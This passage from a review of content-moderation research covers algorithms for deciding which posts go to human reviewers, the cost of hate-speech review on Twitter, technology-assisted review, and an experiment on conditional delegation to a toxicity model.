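The bound comes from two limits that both depend on β. The loss from posts that nobody reviews exceeds the benchmark's loss by at most w/β per period, so a larger β lowers this limit. But the queue for each type can grow to β × r × ℓ + 1 posts, so a larger β also means longer waits. The paper's choice of β makes both limits grow with the square root of the lifetime.

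No other rule can improve on that growth in general. The paper also proves that, under some conditions, any deterministic rule that doesn't change over time has an average regret of at least √ℓmax / 6, even when the average cost of every type is known.

These results show how losses grow but not how large they will be on a given platform. The bound is weaker when w is large. This would happen, for example, if reviewers worked only on weekdays and the benchmark could save Saturday's posts for Monday without loss from the delay.

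### Learning only from reviewed posts

BACID requires information about how much the posts of each type vary. A platform gets this from reviews, but its own thresholds determine which posts are reviewed. In the earlier example with two thresholds, reviewers saw 600 of 100,000 posts, and 70 of those 600 (11.7%) broke a rule, compared with 0.2% of all posts. The labels also left out all 36 of the model's uncorrected mistakes, which it had made with high confidence. A new model trained only on these labels would overestimate how common violations are and could not learn from those mistakes.

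One remedy is to estimate the value of a review optimistically. The system estimates the loss that a review could avoid, then adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as people review more items of that type. Quadrupling the number of reviews roughly halves the margin. The system therefore defers items of a rarely reviewed type more often, until it has enough data to estimate whether reviewing them is worthwhile.

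Lykouris and Weng show that optimism alone can fail. In their example, text posts are equally likely to be harmful or harmless, while 95% of videos are harmful. A video's lifetime is 1/96 of a text post's, and videos start to arrive only after many text posts have joined the queue. Even with an optimistic estimate, a video's short lifetime makes reviewing it look less valuable. The video queue stays shorter than the text queue, so reviewers always take a text post next.

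With near certainty, nobody ever reviews a video. The system has no data on videos, so it estimates their average cost at zero and keeps them all up. It loses 0.95 per period on each one, while removing them all would lose only 0.05. Reviewing a text post was the better choice each time, if the platform counts only the review's effect on that post. But a few reviews of videos would have corrected the decision on every later video.

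To fix this, Lykouris and Weng add a small second queue for posts whose labels would be useful for later decisions. The resulting algorithm, OLBACID (the first two letters stand for "optimistic" and "label-driven"), works like this:

1. For each type, it calculates a range that probably contains the true average cost.
2. If the range extends clearly above and below zero, the system doesn't know whether to keep or remove posts of that type. It puts the new post in the label queue, if that queue is empty.
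3. Reviewers handle the post in the label queue before any other.
4. All other posts go through the BACID rule, with optimistic estimates of the avoidable loss.

If the range for videos runs from −0.3 to +0.8, for example, the next video goes to the front of the queue. Once the range narrows to 0.6 to 0.95, all of it favors removal, so the system stops reserving reviews for videos. It also stops if the range is narrow and close to zero, because keeping and removing then have nearly the same expected loss.

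The label queue never holds more than one post, so it can't crowd out ordinary reviews for long. The total number of posts that enter it also grows very slowly. If there are two types of post, each post costs +1 or −1, and each type's average cost is at least 0.5 away from zero, the paper's upper limit works out to about 4,200 posts over a million periods. The actual number could be much lower.

Having to learn the averages adds terms to the bound on regret. The main one is K × ℓmax / √T, where T is the number of periods. This term halves each time T quadruples, so in the long run the system does nearly as well as if it had known the averages from the start.

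Reserving a fixed share of reviewers for labelling is simpler, but Lykouris and Weng argue that it wastes reviewers' time when there is little left to learn and can't adapt when the mix of posts changes. OLBACID uses a review for labelling only when the label could change a decision.

A platform with thousands of types would still need many labels, because the system learns about each type separately. A third version, COLBACID, describes each post by a list of features and assumes expected losses are weighted sums of those features. A review of one post then improves the estimates for others that share its features. COLBACID also groups types that take about equally long to review, instead of counting each type's queue separately. Its regret depends on the number of groups and features rather than the number of types.

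Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++*, use randomness instead of optimism to explore. Their method builds on Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of estimates at random, acts as if it were true and updates the estimates with the result. The less the system knows about a kind of post, the more the draws vary, and the more often it tries sending such a post for review. They apply the method to a moderation task in which only reviewed posts provide feedback. But each result arrives before the next decision, so their system doesn't have to allow for a queue. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, study a closer equivalent of the full problem in customer service, where a chatbot passes tasks on to a human agent when necessary.

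### Two systems at Meta

Lykouris and Weng developed BACID partly in response to two accounts of how Meta chooses posts for review, the QUEST paper and a 2022 paper by Avadhanula and colleagues. Lykouris and Weng say both use two thresholds on a post's expected harm, which causes the problems with type B posts and night-time queues.

Avadhanula and colleagues treat the choice of which posts to review as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler has to choose between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. Similarly, a platform can review posts that already look harmful or try posts it knows less about. Their system uses optimistic estimates of average harm. According to Lykouris and Weng, the system doesn't account for how much posts of the same type vary or how a label would improve later decisions, so it could neglect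 a type, as in their video example.

The criticism is stronger for the decision to defer than for the handling of posts already in the queue. Facebook's "review value" for a queued post already reflects more than the probability of a violation. The platform's tools also handle complications that BACID's model leaves out. In QUEST, for example, a post can move between queues, and a video can return for another check. Predicted views change while a post waits, whereas BACID assumes that each post does the same amount of harm in every period of its life.

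### Waiting to see whether a post takes off

Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, drop that last assumption. Two of the four researchers work at Meta. They list three ways in which platforms order the posts in a review queue:

- by the probability that the post breaks a rule;
- by that probability multiplied by the post's views in the last period, a method they attribute to Avadhanula and colleagues;
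- by that probability multiplied by the predicted number of remaining views, a method they attribute to the QUEST paper.

The first two ignore future views. The third uses only their average, and the paper gives an example in which the average isn't enough. Each period, one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers can handle one post. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos cause no more harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart in the first period.

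A new video does more harm than a text post, both now (3 against 2) and on average over its life (15 against 10). Ranking by current or expected harm therefore sends every new video to the reviewers. No text post gets a review, and the platform loses 10 units per period.

Letting each video wait for one period works better. If the video goes viral, reviewers handle it next. If it doesn't, they review the new text post instead. Every video now does 3 units of harm, and half of the text posts do 10, so the average loss is 8. The loss falls because reviewers no longer spend time on videos that don't go viral.

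The paper's algorithm, called OARC (opportunity-adjusted remaining cost), finds this order by putting a price on reviewers' time. Call the price γ. If a post waits, the platform suffers the harm of this period and can then choose again. It never needs to count more than γ for the future, because it can always pay γ for a review next period. The priority of a post is:

harm in this period + expected value of the smaller of γ and the cost of waiting again

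In the example, γ is 10, the amount that reviewing a new text post saves. A video that has just gone viral has a priority of 6 + 10, or 16. A new text post has 2 + 8, or 10. A new video has 3 + 10/2, or 8, so it comes last. Without the cap at γ, the new video's priority would be 15 and it would come before the text post.

For practical use, Gocmen and colleagues propose a simpler version:

priority = probability of a violation × (views in the last period + predicted value of the smaller of γ and the remaining views)

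Suppose two posts are equally likely to break a rule and had the same number of views in the last period. One will certainly get 2,000 more. The other has a 1% chance of getting 500,000 more and will otherwise get none, for an average of 5,000. Ranking by expected views puts the second post above the first. With γ at 10,000, the second post's figure falls to 100, so the first ranks higher. If the second post starts to spread, the system can move it up, but only if it updates its predictions often enough to detect the spread before most people have seen the post.

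Simulations tested this version using the real view histories of YouTube videos and made-up probabilities of a violation. The version reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing methods, over a wide range of reviewer numbers. It could also match an existing method's results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The gains persisted when the probabilities were poorly calibrated. The results support the ordering of the queue, but they can't show how large the gains would be on a real platform, because no reviewers took part and the violations were artificial.

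The paper also proves that the full algorithm comes close to the best possible schedule in large, overloaded systems. Its total excess loss over that schedule grows roughly with the square root of the system's size, so if the numbers of posts and reviewers both grow a hundredfold, the excess loss per post falls to about a tenth.

This priority rule counts only the harm from posts that stay visible. If the platform hides posts while they wait, the harm comes from hiding innocent ones, so the rule would have to multiply the views each post loses by the probability that it violates no policy. A queue that holds both visible and hidden posts would need both calculations, with a weight for each kind of harm.

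### When the model gets worse as the queue grows

All of these algorithms rely on the patterns they learn staying the same. Distribution shift changes those patterns, and if the number of posts also rises, the platform needs more reviews just when reviewers are busiest.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models this combination and treats deferral as a way to ration reviewers' time. One response it recommends is to lower the threshold for deferral while the model is unreliable and let the extra posts build up in the queue. This makes sense if the problem is temporary and reviewers can catch up later, but posts will wait longer for review.

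The paper also finds a limit beyond which no policy can meet a given safety standard without the queue growing forever. Suppose a platform needs 500 reviews an hour to meet its standard, and reviewers can handle 700. If the model gets worse and the same standard requires 900 reviews an hour, the queue grows by 200 posts every hour. Changing the order of the queue can reduce the damage, but reviewers will still fall 200 posts short each hour.

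BACID would keep its queue short in that situation, because it stops deferring a type of post once enough posts are waiting. More of the model's mistakes would then go uncorrected, but a team that watched only waiting times might conclude that the system was working well.

OLBACID could also miss the change. Once it is confident about a type of post, it stops reserving reviews to collect labels, and it gives old labels the same weight as new ones. If 95% of posts of one type used to be harmless but most now contain a new coded insult, the system may keep leaving them up, with few or no reviews to correct it. Giving recent labels more weight would help only if reviewers were still producing them, which is another reason to review a random sample of the model's confident decisions.

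## How much exposure a given number of reviewers can prevent

Before a platform hires more reviewers, it needs to know how much harm they would prevent. Manuel Tonneau and colleagues estimated this for hate speech on Twitter, now X, in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They drew representative samples from all public tweets posted during a 24-hour period in September 2022. The samples totalled 540,000 tweets, covering eight languages and four countries. Three native speakers judged each tweet against Twitter's own policy, which banned attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation.

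Across the eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day in total. Someone who read 200 tweets a day would see a hateful one roughly every two days.

### How a poor classifier can be a useful ranker

Tonneau and colleagues tested widely used open models and Perspective API, a commercial toxicity scorer, in eight languages. Perspective API did best in all eight. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, which gave a yes-or-no answer instead of a score, had high recall but very low precision. It has since had several successors, which the researchers did not test.

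Precision was low even among the highest-scoring tweets. In the top 0.5%, 38% were insults or profanity that did not target a protected group, and others only quoted or mentioned hate speech. A platform using two thresholds would therefore have no safe cut-off for removing hate speech automatically.

The scores were still useful for choosing what people should read, because about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. Suppose 100,000 tweets include 290 hateful ones, and 145 of those are among the 3,200 with the highest scores. Removing all 3,200 would take down 3,055 tweets that weren't hateful, for a precision of 4.5%. If reviewers read the 3,200 instead, they would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. The other 145 hateful tweets are much harder to find because they make up only one in 668 of the remaining tweets.

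The quality of the ranking varied by language. On a measure where 1 is perfect, Perspective API scored 0.31 for French, 0.11 for English and 0.02 for Turkish.

### From the number of reviewers to exposure

The researchers then simulated a review team for each language:

1. They calculated how many tweets the team could review in a day. Each person read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three people read each tweet, so 100 reviewers could handle about 26,700 tweets.
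2. They ranked the day's tweets by predicted hatefulness × log(1 + early engagement). Early engagement means the likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes or so.
3. Reviewers worked down the list until they ran out of time.
4. The exposure prevented was the share of all early engagement with hateful tweets that went to the ones reviewers reached.

A tweet with a hatefulness score of 0.9 and one interaction gets a priority of 0.62. A tweet with a score of 0.5 and 100 interactions gets 2.3, so reviewers see it first. The logarithm keeps a few viral tweets from dominating the list. Raising the second tweet's interactions from 100 to 10,000 would only double its priority.

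The share of exposure that reviewers prevent can differ greatly from coverage (here, the share of hateful tweets they see). If three hateful tweets have 100, 20 and no interactions, and reviewers see only the first, coverage is 33% but they prevent 83% of the exposure. Real engagement is even more uneven. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no early engagement, and the 11% with the most had 80% of the total.

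The researchers used the number of moderators that the company reported for each language in 2023. They assumed that 31% of them worked on hate speech, because hate speech made up 31% of manual decisions in 2024. Teams of this size would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure in the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

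### The cost of preventing 80% of exposure

The table shows the annual cost of preventing 80% of exposure under different assumptions about the reviewers' work. Percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | Positions, all eight languages | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 21,665 | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
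| 3 | 200 | 10,832 | 0.7% | $10.3 million | 4.0% |
| 1 | 100 | 7,222 | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 3,611 | 0.2% | $3.4 million | 1.3% |

The paper's costs and wages imply about 1,100 positions for English and 470 for German in the first row, together only about 7% of the total. Arabic and Turkish, where the models have particular trouble finding hate speech, account for much of the rest.

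Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in all eight languages would cost 7.9% of revenue, about half the 16.6% it would cost to show reviewers 80% of those tweets. German is an exception. Preventing exposure would cost more ($20.7 million) than reaching the same share of tweets ($13.6 million), but the exposure estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $8 million to $30 million. Tonneau and colleagues did not measure how much exposure reviewers would prevent if tweets were ranked by hatefulness alone, so the benefit of adding engagement to the ranking is unknown.

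They call these costs financially feasible because they are well below the maximum fines. The UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue, and Germany's NetzDG allowed up to €50 million. But a company deciding how many reviewers to hire would also consider how likely a fine is. German hate speech was no more likely to be removed than hate speech in other languages, even though NetzDG applied at the time.

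### Testing the assumptions

At 100 tweets an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each. The researchers chose this speed, the top of an estimated range of 75 to 100 items an hour, because tweets are short. Their sensitivity test covers only faster speeds. At 75 an hour, every cost would rise by a third, and the total for all eight languages would reach about 10.5% of revenue.

The table makes using one reviewer per tweet look efficient because the simulation assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they see. If each reviewer instead caught 85% of hateful tweets and cleared 90% of the others, one reviewer would correctly remove about 123 of the 3,200 high-scoring tweets in the earlier example and wrongly remove about 306. A majority vote of three reviewers would correctly remove 136 and wrongly remove 86, if their mistakes were independent. The extra reviews therefore mostly protect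 people who broke no rule, a benefit that a measure of exposure doesn't count.

The simulation also assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used the EU's moderation database to estimate how long illegal posts stayed up in 2024. For hate speech, the estimated average was 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok.

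In a simulation of how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts, removing posts within nine hours on average prevented at least 95% of exposure, but an average delay of a day reduced this to about 60%. If those results apply to Twitter, a team that could prevent 80% of exposure by acting immediately would prevent only about half with a one-day delay. Platforms usually act within a day of receiving a report, so much of the delay probably comes before anyone notices the post. Scoring every post soon after it appears could shorten that part of the delay.

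The Twitter simulation also ranks a whole day's tweets at once, whereas real reviewers face a changing queue.

The simulation uses the same ten minutes of engagement to rank a tweet and to measure how much exposure removing it prevents. In practice, those interactions have already happened by the time a reviewer sees the tweet, so the platform can prevent only later ones. In the simulation, a hateful tweet with no early engagement gets a priority of zero, and missing it counts as no exposure, even if it spreads an hour later. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well the ranking would predict which tweets will spread.

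The study may overestimate the costs because the researchers used publicly available models without training them on their own data. A platform could probably rank tweets better by training a model on years of its reviewers' decisions, so it would need fewer reviewers.

### Enforcement in 2022 and later

Twitter's actual enforcement was weak. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone five months later, and users may have deleted some of those themselves. Account suspensions, which only Twitter could impose, made up 8.6 percentage points of that 20.4%. Hateful tweets were about as likely to disappear as neutral ones, after adjusting for differences in language, account and type of tweet. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear, and adult content was 17 points more likely.

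Violent hate speech was no more likely to be removed than other hate speech. But the random language samples contained only 60 violent tweets, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 15 percentage points.

These figures describe tweets from the month before Elon Musk bought the company, but the 24.5% estimate also uses staffing figures from a year later, after job cuts.

X's *DSA Transparency Report* for a later period, April to September, lists 1,275 moderators. German is the main working language of 69 of them and a second language for another 71. If 31% of these 140 German speakers worked on hate speech, that would be about 43 reviewers, compared with the 470 positions in the simulation.

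X had also come to rely on measures other than removal. It restricted the reach of about 53,000 posts for hateful conduct in Germany during those six months and removed fewer than 500 under the same policy. A study that counted only removals would miss most of this enforcement. INACH, an international network of groups that oppose online hate, points out that X's April 2025 report doesn't meaningfully connect the number of hate speech reports to the number of removals.

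More recent checks also differ from the 2022 audit in that they measure how quickly platforms respond to expert groups. In late 2025, 41 organisations sent platforms 3,356 reports of alleged illegal hate speech, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published X's assessment under code of conduct* (2026). The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) states that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube reviewed most of their reports within 24 hours. These checks don't measure how much hate speech goes unreported.

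The decisions may still be poor. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,400 disputed decisions to leave up reported hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). None of these later figures comes from a random sample of posts, so they can't show whether the 2022 removal rate has changed.

### Using reviews to retrain the model

In the Twitter simulation, the model never learns from the reviewers' decisions. Technology-assisted review, which Yang and colleagues adapted from civil litigation, uses each batch of decisions to improve the ranking for the next. Tonneau and colleagues fix the number of reviewers and measure the exposure prevented, while Yang and colleagues set a target of finding 80% of violations and look for the lowest-cost way to reach it.

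Their experiment started with one violating comment and one harmless one. The researchers trained a simple model on these two, then used it to score the rest of the collection and pick 100 or 200 more comments for labelling. They then retrained the model on everything labelled so far. They compared three ways of picking the next batch: at random, by highest score, and by uncertainty.

If every review costs the same, the total cost of stopping the training at any point is:

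total cost = reviews so far + further reviews needed to find 80% of violations

In the second part, the final model ranks the remaining comments and people read down the list. Suppose that after 4,000 training reviews, people would need to read another 1,500 comments to reach the target, for a total of 5,500. If another 1,000 training reviews improve the model enough to cut the remaining work to 400, the total falls to 5,400, so the extra training saves only 100 reviews.

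The table shows the average total number of reviews, including those used for training, with batches of 100:

| Collection | Comments labelled for training | Random | Highest score | Most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 202 | 52,948 | 60,752 | 52,210 |
| Wikipedia | 2,002 | 47,805 | 46,673 | 29,387 |
| Wikipedia | 8,002 | 47,106 | 25,950 | 21,144 |
| ASKfm | 8,002 | 42,385 | 30,709 | 30,442 |

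The method's savings of up to 55% are relative to training on random comments. The best result saves 77% compared with having people read a random 80% of the Wikipedia collection, which would take 92,590 reviews. For ASKfm, a question-and-answer site, the paper puts that baseline at 90,958 reviews, but it describes the collection as 61,232 question-and-answer pairs, 80% of which is only about 49,000. Against that smaller baseline, the saving is about 38%.

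Picking uncertain comments worked best for common violations, because the highest-scoring ones were often too similar to teach the model much. For rare violations, picking the highest-scoring comments worked about equally well, since even those were uncertain.

Extra training eventually increases the total cost. For typical rare violations, the increase began after about 44 batches, shortly before the training reviews alone had found 80% of the violations.

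The best time to stop training also depends on who does the labelling. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows*, consider cases in which senior lawyers label the training documents and cheaper staff review the rest. In one test, when training reviews cost ten times as much as later ones, stopping after nine batches instead of 20 cut the total cost by 41%. When the costs were equal, the best choice was to keep training until the target was reached. A platform that uses policy experts to label its training posts would have the same cost reason to stop early.

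A real team also has to find out when it has reached 80%, so people have to label a random sample to estimate how many violations remain. The moderation experiment avoided this step because the researchers already had every label. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that a larger sample helps a team stop closer to the point that requires the least reviewing, but the sample has to be reviewed too.

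A random sample must be large when violations are rare. At the rate of hate speech in the Twitter audit, it would need about 34,500 tweets to include 100 hateful ones. An estimate of 80% based on those 100 would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

On a live platform, new posts keep arriving, so there is no final stopping point. Yang and colleagues' 80% target also counts a comment that nobody reads the same as one that thousands see. A platform could keep their retraining method but measure success by how much exposure it prevents.

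## Conditional delegation and the toxicity experiment

The systems described so far choose posts for review by a number, such as a toxicity score, an estimated chance of error or a predicted count of views. If the number is wrong in the same places as the model, no reviewer sees the mistake. With conditional delegation, people decide in advance where the model may act. They look at its decisions on different kinds of post and give it authority over only the kinds it seems to handle well. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) proposed this design in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* and tested it in a controlled experiment on toxic comments.

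### How a person sets the model's scope

A set of inputs on which the model is reliable is called a trustworthy region. In the experiment, each region consisted of the comments that contain a particular word. A person finds these regions as follows:

1. Search for a word, such as a common insult.
2. Read some of the matching comments, each shown with the model's prediction of "toxic" or "non-toxic".
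3. If the predictions look right, add the word to a list of rules.
4. Repeat with other words.

Once the system is running, it acts on a comment only if the comment contains a listed word and the model predicts that it is toxic. The system may hide the comment or report it to a moderator, depending on the community's policy.

The person needs to see the model's predictions but doesn't need correct labels or access to the model's workings. This suits a volunteer moderator who gets a ready-made model and has no test results for their own forum. But judging a region from a few examples is imprecise. If someone reads 20 flagged comments containing a particular word and finds two mistakes, the model's precision on that word could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

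### AutoModerator and the model alone

Many volunteer moderators on Reddit already write lists of words for AutoModerator, a program that can report or delete every comment containing a listed word, whatever the word means in context. Conditional delegation keeps the list and adds the model's prediction as a second condition.

This invented example compares the two designs with a model that acts on its own. The only rule is the word "trash".

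| Comment | Toxic? | Model predicts toxic? | AutoModerator | Model alone | Conditional delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You're trash, get off this site" | Yes | Yes | Reports | Reports | Reports |
| "I forgot to take the trash out" | No | No | Reports | Ignores | Ignores |
| "That solo killed me, I'm dead" | No | Yes | Ignores | Reports | Ignores |
| "Nobody would miss you if you vanished" | Yes | Yes | Ignores | Reports | Ignores |
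| "My idiot dog ate the trash again" | No | Yes | Reports | Reports | Reports |

Conditional delegation makes one wrongful report, while the other two designs make two each. It also misses the fourth comment, which the model alone would have caught. Both of the other designs also report everything it reports, so with the same list and model it can't find more toxic comments than either of them, and its advantage must come from avoiding wrongful reports.

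Both simpler designs have annoyed moderators. For *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (2019), Jhaver, Birman and colleagues worked as Reddit moderators for more than a year and interviewed 16 others about AutoModerator. According to Lai and colleagues, the study found that AutoModerator made moderation more efficient but could also create unnecessary work, and that moderators needed better tools for checking how their keyword rules performed. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) also noted that people still had to clean up after it. When Lai and colleagues let a version of their model report comments on one Reddit community, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments.

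Reddit plans to replace AutoModerator's enforcement functions with newer tools, according to The Next Web (2026). The main tool, Rules Hub, uses large language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule. Moderators choose which rules the software enforces and whether it sends violations to the review queue, filters them or removes them immediately, as Social Media Today reports. They can also test a rule on older posts before enabling it, according to Android Authority. This resembles conditional delegation because moderators can inspect the model's decisions before giving it authority. They set its scope by choosing rules instead of words.

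### A model trained on one site and used on two

Lai and colleagues trained their model on about 70,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The model consists of two copies of BERT. The first picks out the words that matter most in a comment, and the second predicts from those words alone whether the comment is toxic. The selected words therefore explain the prediction in a limited sense.

The researchers then used the model on two collections. The first was another 23,000 comments from the same Wikipedia dataset, which Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon built for *Ex Machina* (2016), a study of personal attacks. At least ten people judged each comment, and the majority decided whether it was an attack.

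Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019) presented the second collection in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*. They chose ten Reddit communities from a magazine's list of toxic ones, searched popular threads for hateful keywords and kept the conversations around each match. Three people judged each comment, and it counted as hate speech if at least two of them agreed that it was.

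| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | about 23,000 | 22,324 |
| Share labelled toxic | about 12% | 24% |
| Model's precision | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Model's recall | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Model's accuracy | 0.95 | 0.78 |

On Reddit, almost half the comments the model flagged were labeled harmless. Raising the model's confidence threshold to 0.93 improved precision to only 0.58.

Part of this drop occurs because the two datasets define toxicity differently. The Wikipedia labels cover personal attacks of any kind, while the Reddit labels cover only attacks on people for characteristics such as race, religion or sex. A model trained on Wikipedia should flag a comment that calls another user an idiot, but under the Reddit labels that flag is a mistake. The Reddit test therefore changes the community, the writing style and the definition of toxicity at once, and a forum that adopts a ready-made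 model may face all three changes.

### What the participants did

The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They excluded six who judged two or fewer of the four practice comments correctly, leaving 234. About two-thirds of them said they knew little or nothing about content moderation.

Each participant wrote rules for one of the two collections, using one of four versions of the tool:

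- **Manual rules.** Participants could search and read comments but saw nothing from the model. Their rules reported every match, as AutoModerator does.
- **Predicted labels.** Participants also saw the model's prediction for each comment, and their rules reported only matches that it predicted were toxic.
- **Local explanations.** The tool also highlighted the words behind each "toxic" prediction.
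- **Global explanations.** In addition to the highlights, participants saw a list of the 15 words that the model relied on most often across the whole collection.

The tool showed how many comments matched each rule and, except in the manual version, how many of those the model flagged. It never showed the correct labels. Participants had to submit at least ten rules and could then stop whenever they were satisfied. Most stopped soon after the tenth, and the average was between 10.6 and 12.3 rules, depending on the version. The task took about 10 to 13 minutes.

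On top of their basic pay, participants earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, with a minimum bonus of zero and a maximum of $2. Because the reward and penalty are equal, adding a word to the rules raises the bonus, within those limits, whenever more than half of the extra comments it reports are toxic. A community that wants moderators to be more cautious about wrongful removals would need a larger penalty.

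### Two kinds of precision

Lai and colleagues measured the quality of each participant's list in two ways. **Average precision** is calculated separately for each rule and then averaged:

average precision = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of rules, and P for each rule is the share of toxic comments among those that contain the word and that the model flags. **Union precision** treats the whole list as one system:

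union precision = toxic comments reported by any rule / all comments reported by any rule

For the manual rules, both measures leave out the model's prediction and count every match.

Suppose someone writes two rules. Under the first, the system reports 10 comments, of which 9 are toxic. Under the second, it reports 90 other comments, of which 45 are toxic. Average precision is 70%, the mean of 90% and 50%. Union precision, which counts a comment only once even if it matches several rules, is 54%, because the second rule produces 90 of the 100 reports. Union precision is the better guide to what a community would experience, since users see the reports, not the list of rules.

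Neither measure includes the toxic comments that the rules miss. Someone whose rules reported a single comment, correctly, would score 100% on both.

### Precision rose on both sites

The table shows union precision. The figures for rules are averages across participants.

| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Manual rules | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Delegation, predicted labels | 0.94 | 0.68 |
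| Delegation, local explanations | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Delegation, global explanations | 0.94 | 0.59 |

On Wikipedia, about 11 of every 100 comments that the model reported on its own were harmless, compared with about 6 with delegation and 21 with manual rules. Lai and colleagues call this complementary performance because people and the model did better together than either did alone. This is a good result for participants who had no training as moderators and worked for only a few minutes, although a stricter setting of the same model can also raise precision on Wikipedia.

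On Reddit, delegation was again more precise than the model alone, but it did no better than manual rules. The small gap between manual rules and delegation with predicted labels could be due to chance, but the larger gap for delegation with global explanations was statistically significant. Average precision was almost the same in all four groups, at 0.61 to 0.63, so the groups differed mainly in how precise their most common rules were.

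Manual rules did well there because comments containing a few particular slurs and insults were almost always hateful in that collection. When a word identifies hate speech that reliably, the model's prediction adds little and can wrongly clear some comments. But Qian and colleagues collected the data in a way that favours keywords. They took comments from communities with a reputation for toxicity, where a slur is probably more likely to be an attack than a quotation or a complaint about the word. They also found conversations by searching for hateful keywords, so hateful conversations without those words never entered the dataset. On Reddit as a whole, a list of slurs would probably be less precise and catch a smaller share of hate speech.

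### Reward gives a different ranking

The researchers' second score, reward, comes from the bonus calculation. It is the number of toxic comments reported minus the number of harmless ones, so it depends on coverage (here, how many comments the rules report) as well as precision. Lai and colleagues did not report reward for the model alone, but their other figures allow an estimate. On Wikipedia, the model finds 71% of about 2,700 attacks, or roughly 1,920. At a precision of 0.89, it also reports about 240 harmless comments, so its reward is about 1,700.

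| | Wikipedia | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone (estimate) | about 1,700 | about 600 |
| Manual rules | 488 | 1,722 |
| Delegation, predicted labels | 860 | 1,514 |
| Delegation, local explanations | 846 | 1,188 |
| Delegation, global explanations | 941 | 984 |

By this score, delegation comes second on both sites. On Wikipedia, it scores higher than manual rules but only about half as high as letting the model act on everything. On Reddit, it scores higher than the model but lower than manual rules, although only the gap between manual rules and delegation with global explanations was statistically significant.

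The researchers trust precision more than reward, because a few words can change the reward greatly. On Reddit, two common insults gave rewards of about 1,300 and 1,200 when each was used alone as a delegation rule, and the third-best word gave only about 400. A participant who didn't think of those two insults had little chance of a high reward.

The Wikipedia result can't be explained that way. The figures for predicted labels imply that a typical participant's rules correctly reported about 920 attacks and wrongly reported about 60 harmless comments. Compared with the model alone, delegation produced about 1,000 fewer correct reports and about 180 fewer wrongful ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful report is more than five times as bad as a missed attack.

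### The result depends on how common attacks are

Attacks are far rarer on real discussion pages than they were in the test. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found that 0.9% were attacks. They raised the share in their dataset by adding many comments from users blocked for personal attacks.

The next table applies the same rates of correct and wrongful reports to 100,000 comments, of which 900 are attacks. The delegation row uses the rates from the group that saw only predicted labels.

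| | Attacks reported | Harmless comments reported | Precision | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 640 | 1,150 | 36% | −510 |
| Manual rules | 220 | 880 | 20% | −660 |
| Delegation | 305 | 275 | 53% | 30 |

Delegation now has the best reward of the three. It loses about 335 correct reports but avoids about 880 wrongful ones, which is worthwhile unless a missed attack is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful report. In the main example, missed harm has a weight of 10 and a wrongful removal has a weight of 4. That ratio is 2.5, so delegation and the model alone would be almost equally good.

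These estimates are rough because averages across participants don't convert exactly into counts, and because most of the harmless comments in the dataset came from users whom Wikipedia had blocked. Those users may write more heated comments than others, so the model may make fewer false alarms on ordinary discussions, which would make all three designs more precise than the table shows. Even so, avoiding false alarms clearly matters more when attacks are rarer, and restricting the model's scope reduces false alarms.

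### People chose swear words over ordinary ones

The participants might have found many more attacks with different words. In every group, the ten most popular rules were all profanity, insults or slurs. Yet the most valuable delegation rule that anyone wrote for Wikipedia was the word "you", which alone would have earned a reward of 1,272, more than the average participant earned with a whole list. "I" was second, with 820, and "your", "my", "do" and "go" were also in the top ten.

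Conditional delegation can use the word "you" as a rule because the model is good at telling an attack on someone from an ordinary reply. AutoModerator could not use the same rule, since most comments that contain "you" are harmless. This is the clearest advantage of conditional delegation over manual rules, but few participants used it.

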